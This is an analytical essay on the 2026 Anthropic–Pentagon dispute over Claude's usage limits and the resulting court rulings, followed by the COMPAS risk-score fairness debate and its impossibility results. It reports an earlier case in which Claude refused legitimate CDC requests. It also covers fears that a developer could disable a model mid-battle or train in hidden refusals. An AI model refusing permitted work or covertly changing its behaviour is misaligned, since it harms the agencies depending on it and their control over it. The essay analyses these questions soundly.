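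The dispute about values would remain even if autonomous weapons raised no legal problems. If a weapon followed distinction and proportionality better than any soldier, and a commander answered for everything it did, someone worried only about gaps in the law should be satisfied. Asaro and Heyns would still object, and so should anyone who agrees with UNESCO that people should not hand life and death decisions to machines. No battlefield record could settle that disagreement, because both sides already agree on the facts.

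The two disputes are hard to separate in Geneva because participants can use one to avoid the other. Russia can say that existing law suffices without having to argue that machines may kill people. The ICRC can cite the risk of unlawful attacks to seek support from governments that would never accept an argument based on dignity. Military advantage is also a motive. Russia openly asks for a balance with defence interests, and a state that expects to gain from autonomous weapons has a reason to find existing law adequate, whatever its values.

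## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers also disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. This normative standard came from the private company's own terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. The government then declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and two courts have reached opposite results on whether the government was entitled to do so.

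### From contract talks to the courts

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and notes that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

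In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use before the model could go on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

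Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

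The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, because Congress sends cases under the newer law straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's needs during "an active military conflict" than to one company's finances.

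Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

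### Two different objections

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population. Better models would make this objection stronger.

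Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought current models were too unreliable to run them, and said that the guardrails needed for proper oversight did not exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. If the models became reliable and the oversight existed, Anthropic would no longer have its stated reason for refusing, though Asaro and Heyns's objection based on dignity would still apply.

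The claim about reliability was reasonable at the time. Even Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed to comply with the law in the WARBENCH tests, which asked only for written recommendations. Models have improved since, so the claim needs new evidence. Amodei's statement also gave no error rate at which he would lift the limit, so the Pentagon could not tell how reliable a model would have to be.

The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence, and Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for it, so he was not defending privacy as a universal value. Domestic surveillance does pose a distinct danger, because a government can use what it learns about its own voters to stay in power. Limiting it for that reason helps protect American democracy, but it doesn't protect a person in Berlin or Lagos whose messages are analyzed with the same model.

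### The government's case

The government mainly argued that authority over the armed forces belongs to the elected president, because Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the military wanted either of the forbidden uses. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, but it still refused to accept any limit set by a company.

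The second argument was that a constrained model might fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A ship's crew facing a swarm of drones would have no time for the call. In a civilian precedent from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked to correct the problem, but the refusals had already shown that a model with the wrong restrictions can hinder an agency doing legitimate work.

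Michael also doubted that the Pentagon could rely on the company in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the government did not identify any attempt to stop it. The government's lawyers argued that inspection could not resolve these doubts, because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

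The argument from authority is convincing about who should command an army, and Amodei accepted it on that point. That does not mean every company must sell the army whatever it asks for. The argument about failure is stronger if Anthropic could stop or change Claude during an operation, which depends on where the limits are.

### Contract, safeguards and character

A developer can limit a model through a contract that binds its users, separate safety software, or the model's training. Anthropic's two limits for the military were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the terms.

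On the commercial version of Claude, safety software that monitors the model from outside can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does.

Training shapes how the model itself responds, and Anthropic describes the character it wants in a public document called Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version asks Claude to be safe, ethical and helpful, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also asks Claude to support checks on power whether or not the law requires them, which is a higher standard than "any lawful use". Its short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to make biological weapons that could kill large numbers of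 people, but does not mention autonomous weapons as such. The constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it may not describe Claude Gov.

Officially, the dispute was only about the contract, but the government's fears were about Anthropic's influence over the model itself. Michael warned in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Lin found no evidence for this. A model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the claim about mid-battle interference and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgements into a future version.

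Accepting "any lawful use" would not have removed that risk. A company could sign the clause and still train its model to refuse certain orders, or reject the clause and deliver a model that obeyed every order. The government's best answer is that a company willing to lose a large contract over a principle may also build that principle into its product. That is possible, and testing could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which one would not expect from a company planning to tamper with its product.

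Any model the Pentagon buys or trains will reflect someone's values. Even a model trained to obey every lawful order has to judge which orders are lawful and what to do when an order is unclear. Its developer influences those judgements through the examples it chooses and how it grades answers. The Pentagon can influence them too, by specifying the behaviour it wants and testing for it, or by training a model itself.

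### What the courts decided

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The table compares Lin's ruling with the appeals court majority's, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises it.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
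| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, for refusing a contract term |
| Did the government have to give notice first? | Yes | No, because it had to act quickly |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Michael's memo complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

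The majority instead attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon continued negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term. But his refusal was also a public criticism of the Pentagon, so the timing fits both accounts of what provoked the government.

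The majority held that, under the newer law, a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions, so the company could affect how military systems work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

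Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive interference, which would not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She did not address free speech because she thought the law gave Hegseth no power to act.

The wording gives the majority some support, because the older law is about adversaries and Congress used the broader phrase "any person" in 2018. But every developer shapes its model through training. If that counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the Pentagon could treat almost any AI supplier it stopped trusting as a risk. Anthropic makes this objection in its petition, which warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).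 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had explained what threats it had in mind.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract.

### Is "any lawful use" enough?

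Other developers were more willing to accept the Pentagon's standard. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had military contracts, and by late February all three had agreed to supply the Pentagon's new internal network. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they had accepted the wording. OpenAI made a new deal hours after the government banned Anthropic. OpenAI said the deal allowed all lawful purposes and included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that were tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. Such limits add little to what the government's own rules already forbid. In a staff memo, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

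Legality has advantages as a standard. Elected legislators make the law, anyone can read it, and courts can enforce it. It is also the same for every supplier. The Pentagon buys from thousands of companies, and if each added its own moral code, a commander would have to remember which uses each company prohibited. A lawful-use standard still limits the military, because the laws of war apply.

The weakness of "any lawful use" is that legislators can forbid only what they have thought of. When investigators had to piece together a person's life from scattered records by hand, the work involved protected most people. AI removes that protection without any change in the law, so the clause comes to cover things no legislator voted to allow. This may also explain how Parnell could call mass surveillance illegal while Amodei said some of it was legal. Parnell may have meant spying without legal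 authority, while Amodei was including the analysis of data the government had bought. The Pentagon's clause would permit that analysis.

The Pentagon largely writes its own rules for weapons. A later defense secretary could rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and in Geneva the United States has opposed new binding rules. If the government makes legality the only standard, it is partly setting its own limits, because it helps decide what is legal.

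Commanders also need military lawyers to tell them when an order is unlawful. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 without explanation. He said he wanted lawyers who did not "exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything". Military lawyers are often the only people who can object before an operation begins, so the firings make the law a weaker safeguard, though they do not show that anyone broke it.

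Legality is therefore necessary but often not enough for new technology. Even where the law has a gap, Anthropic's rule may not be the right way to fill it.

### What entitles a company to set a limit

Anthropic's simplest claim is that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they object to, just as a printer may turn down a pamphlet. That principle entitles the company to refuse, but not to keep the contract, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose a supplier whose views were closer to its own.

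Anthropic's knowledge of its product gives it a further claim to a say in how it is used, mainly in weapons. A crane's manufacturer states the greatest load it can lift, and a builder who ignores the figure is reckless. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic knows better than most how much AI can infer from scattered data. But how much a government may know about its citizens is a political question, and building language models does not qualify anyone to answer it. The company's objection to surveillance therefore has to rest on conscience, meaning its unwillingness to take part in something it believes is wrong.

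Another supplier might, as a matter of conscience, forbid the military to use its model to defend a particular ally. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was entitled to its limits, but that this supplier would not be, needs a reason other than the company's sincerity. The reason might be that Anthropic's limits protect people's rights and lives, but the other supplier could say the same of its refusal to take part in a war.

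A company's limits are easier to justify when it discloses them before the sale and the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms, and by Hegseth's account it had many other vendors. So "veto" is an exaggeration, since the limits applied to Claude and not to the armed forces. The word would be more accurate if only one company made a capable enough model, or if all the leading companies agreed on the same limits, because a few unelected executives would then be setting military policy. A limit trained into a model without the buyer's knowledge would be hard to defend even if the limit itself were good.

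Cancelling the contract would have been an ordinary business decision, but the government's designation also barred Anthropic from working as a subcontractor on military systems. The company estimated that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. If suppliers cannot afford to refuse, they will all accept "any lawful use" as the standard.

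Congress could decide both questions itself. During the dispute, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for binding rules on AI in national security. A statute would apply to the Pentagon no matter which company's model it used, and voters could press Congress to change it. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its terms whenever it likes, and it dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

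## COMPAS and the rival meanings of fairness

COMPAS is a risk score that courts, jails and probation offices across the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the private company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score treated Black and white defendants alike. The two sides agreed on most of the figures but used different definitions of fairness. Researchers soon proved that a risk score can almost never satisfy both definitions, so anyone who uses one has to choose between them.

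Anthropic wrote its limits on Claude into a contract that the Pentagon could read. The moral choices in a risk score are harder to see because they take the form of statistics, such as the share of harmless people the score labels dangerous.

### How COMPAS produces a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It uses information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* counted 137 questions. Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but the company treats the exact calculation as a trade secret.

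The software produces several scores from 1 to 10, including one for any new crime and one for violent crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score ranks the defendant against a national sample, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

COMPAS predicts how a group of similar people will behave, as a car insurer's tables do. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The department expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do.

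Probation and parole departments first used tools like COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment. Broward County in Florida uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and some courts consult it in sentencing. The harm a mistaken score does depends on how the score is used. A score that is too high may do little damage if it leads to a place on a drug programme, but it can also keep someone in jail for months.

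### What Wisconsin's judges may do with it

The leading American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record and the risk score. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

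Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check its secret formula, it described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The court unanimously rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record, that the score was only one piece of information about him, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women.

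The answer about secrecy is only partly convincing. Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he could not have argued that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because nobody outside the company knew what that weight was.

The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- The score may help a judge assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor.
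- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- Any report that includes a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has checked it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These restrictions are hard to apply to Loomis's own case. Deciding that he could not live safely in the community meant sending him to prison, so using the score for the first decision, which was permitted, also meant using it for the second, which was not. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. A judge who had relied heavily on the score could say the same in good faith, because people are poor at telling which of several reasons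 moved them.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining COMPAS, although the lawyers at the hearing could answer few questions about how the tool worked. The ruling leaves much to each judge's discretion, while Europe and China have written general rules for court software.

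### ProPublica's figures from Broward County

The warning about minority offenders cites research that ProPublica published seven weeks before the ruling. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They calculated error rates from 7,214 people they could follow for two years. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket or missed court date, led to a jail booking within that time. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

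| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All rated medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Critics thought it unfair to count medium scores as predictions of crime, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio of false alarm rates grew to about three to one.

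Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as great after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

A flaw in ProPublica's data made reoffending look more common than it was. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the cutoff date for including people and finds that 36.2% reoffended within two years, not 45.1%. The correction would lower the percentages in the last row of the table but has little effect on the error rates in the other rows, which ProPublica's accusation depends on.

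### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe pointed to the last row. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same for both groups. Other researchers pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score from 1 to 10 also reoffended at about the same rate, a property called calibration. Chouldechova checked the Broward data and found that both claims were approximately true.

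Northpointe and ProPublica used different denominators. Northpointe calculated the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, while ProPublica calculated the share of non-reoffenders who had been flagged. A judge knows a defendant's score but not the future, so Northpointe's figure is more useful in the courtroom. ProPublica's figure is one that a man in jail who would have committed no crime has more reason to care about.

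Calibration for race does not guarantee calibration for other groups. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. The county was therefore treating women unfairly by Northpointe's own test. The Wisconsin court's willingness to let a score consider sex makes sense given this gap.

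### Why a score cannot satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic links the two sides' figures. It uses four quantities:

- the base rate, *p*, the share of a group who reoffend
- the predictive value, PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend
- the false negative rate, FNR, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses
- the false positive rate, FPR, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags

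In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of those flagged reoffend and the score misses 40% of reoffenders.

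| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though the score is equally reliable in both groups. This gap can arise without anyone using race or holding a prejudice. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal predictive values made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

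A designer can change where the imbalance falls but cannot eliminate it. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, the score would have to miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar tradeoff in the real data, where equal false positive rates would have meant missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. If both groups had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, then 67% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, but only 46% of those flagged in group B. People flagged in group B could then object that the label was much less accurate for their group.

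Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities and not just yes-or-no labels. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
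- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts everyone perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. If *x* is the average score of reoffenders and *y* is the average score of everyone else, the balance conditions make *x* and *y* each the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score, *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, equal to its base rate *p*. Rearranging gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

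Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can meet all three conditions even approximately only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also covers human judges, because it applies to probability estimates whether they come from software or from someone's experience. Abolishing risk scores would therefore leave the conflict in place but hidden.

Nearly everyone in the COMPAS dispute accepted that courts should treat Black and white defendants equally, and the theorem does not make fairness a matter of taste or culture. A pluralist can say that equal reliability and equal error rates are both real values and that courts must sometimes sacrifice one. But even when people agree that an algorithm should be "fair", a programmer doesn't know what to implement until someone says which statistic the word refers to.

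### The case for a score that means the same for everyone

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the idea that courts must choose between two kinds of unfairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he examines eleven statistical tests of fairness and argues that only calibration could be a requirement. He describes an obviously fair prediction and checks which tests it fails.

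Suppose each person gets a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could predict better. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

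| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Average score where the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The rooms have equal base rates, yet the algorithm makes more mistakes about people in room B because more of their coins are close to even. Nobody in room B is treated unjustly. Apart from calibration, the algorithm fails every test on Hedden's list, including Northpointe's simpler test of equal predictive value. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a prediction unfair. Calibration remains a plausible requirement because without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups, which looks like treating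 people differently because of their group.

Hedden's coin example shows that a fair algorithm can fail a test of fairness, so passing that test cannot be necessary for fairness. It is less clear how much this helps to defend COMPAS. Hedden admits that race, unlike a room number, has a history of oppression and affects the facts on which a prediction relies. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas COMPAS's prediction about a defendant is based on what similar people did. They argue that a test that is unnecessary for predictions from a coin's own label may still be necessary for predictions from group data. This is a good reason not to apply the coin example directly to a courtroom, though it does not show that equal error rates are the right test there.

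In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether fairness requires calibration. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes a hiring procedure unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, an employer's interview scores might predict performance better for one group of applicants than for another, but few people would call the employer biased for that reason alone.

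A score can also be calibrated even if its developer ignores relevant evidence. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people will reoffend, and that a developer could use their records to identify most of those who will not. A developer who disliked the group could ignore the records and give everyone a score of 0.5. The score would be perfectly calibrated, but a court that detained everyone at 0.5 or above would jail 500 people who would not have reoffended. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and suggests that an algorithm may also have to avoid using group membership or stand-ins for it.

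### The case for comparing errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that Northpointe's measure concerns the wrong question, because a score's reliability bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is usually about what to do. In one of her examples, a mother found a bat in the house where her baby was sleeping. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies but recommended the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable if Bill sues him but acquit him if the state prosecutes him, although her belief is the same in both trials.

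The right cutoff for a risk score depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a reoffender is *k* times as bad as detaining a harmless person, detention makes sense whenever the chance of reoffending is above 1/(*k* + 1). Chouldechova cites estimates for *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cutoff somewhere between 28% and 6%. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio would put the cutoff at 91%, whereas only about 60% of the people in Broward County with medium or high scores reoffended. Blackstone was writing about convictions rather than a night in jail, but the range from 6% to 91% shows how much the cutoff depends on *k*, which the software cannot supply.

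Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The score was more likely to misclassify Black defendants who did not reoffend than those who did, while the reverse was true for white defendants. It would be plainly unfair if someone had openly set out to be cautious with one race and generous with the other.

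Hellman treats unequal ratios as a warning that the data may be biased or that the score may be adding to an earlier injustice, and does not claim that they are unfair in themselves. This brings her closer to Hedden than their conclusions suggest, since he allows that unequal errors can be evidence of unfairness. The coin example, where the ratios are 3 and 1, shows that an innocent process can also produce unequal ratios. They disagree more about calibration, which Hedden would probably require and Hellman regards mainly as a guide to belief.

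Hellman is right that reliability alone cannot justify jailing anyone. But belief and action are harder to separate in court than in her examples. A judge who knows that a "high risk" label means a 67% chance for one group and 46% for another has a reason to treat the groups differently. Without that knowledge, the judge will jail people on weaker evidence in one group than in the other. Both sides' figures are therefore relevant to what a judge ought to do. When base rates differ, even a well-calibrated score can be expected to produce unequal errors, so these are weak evidence of bias until someone has checked where the base rates come from.

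Hellman's remedy is to make scores more accurate, since fewer mistakes overall leave less room for unequal ones. This may mean letting the software use race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a formula that does not use race has to give it the same weight for both. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race, but Hellman argues that it does so less often than they think. Hedden also allows for changing what happens after the prediction, for instance by using different cutoffs for different groups, or for changing the social conditions that produced the difference in risk.

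The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a mathematical compromise in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Their criterion, Spanning, is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore depends partly on how strictly one insists that a score mean the same for everyone. A court that adopted Spanning would still have to relax that requirement somewhat, and would owe an explanation to the people for whom the score was less exact.

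### Arrests in place of crimes

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute counted arrests or charges, because nobody has a record of every crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people whom ProPublica counted as harmless had probably committed crimes without being caught.

If police caught all offenders at the same rate, using arrests to measure reoffending would only add noise. Suppose instead that there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 400 people in each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 60% of its offenders but only 30% of the second group's. The records will show 240 reoffenders in the first group and 120 in the second. A score that learned from these records would rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.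 Researchers who tested the score against later arrests would find it well calibrated, because those arrests would reflect the same difference in policing.

Arrests affect the score as well as the test. The report on Loomis recorded 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while he was on parole. Northpointe's guide says that COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. A person whom police stop often will build up a longer record than an equally law-abiding person whom they leave alone, which raises the score.

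How far this happened in Broward County is uncertain, because the published figures cannot separate a difference in behaviour from a difference in policing. The bias is probably smaller for offences that victims nearly always report. But the problem weakens Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's accusation, since ProPublica needed only to show that something might be wrong. Northpointe offered calibration as proof that the score was fair, but calibration against arrests proves only that the score predicts arrests.

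Hellman's worry about earlier injustice would remain even if crime records were perfect. If discrimination in schools and hiring left one group with less education and fewer jobs, and this raised its members' risk of reoffending, an accurate score would disadvantage them again in court. A judge may still have to detain someone who is dangerous because of past injustice, but that injustice is a reason to fund supervision or treatment before resorting to jail.

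### Do the scores improve decisions?

Courts accept these difficulties because they expect better predictions than a judge could make alone. The evidence that COMPAS predicts well is mixed. ProPublica found that 61% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, but only 20% of those it flagged for violence committed a violent crime. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the risk categories ranked them correctly 63.6% of the time. Northpointe's own study reported 68%, just under the 70% the company calls satisfactory. A New York state study found the accuracy satisfactory, and a California study found it good enough for predicting crime in general but not violent crime.

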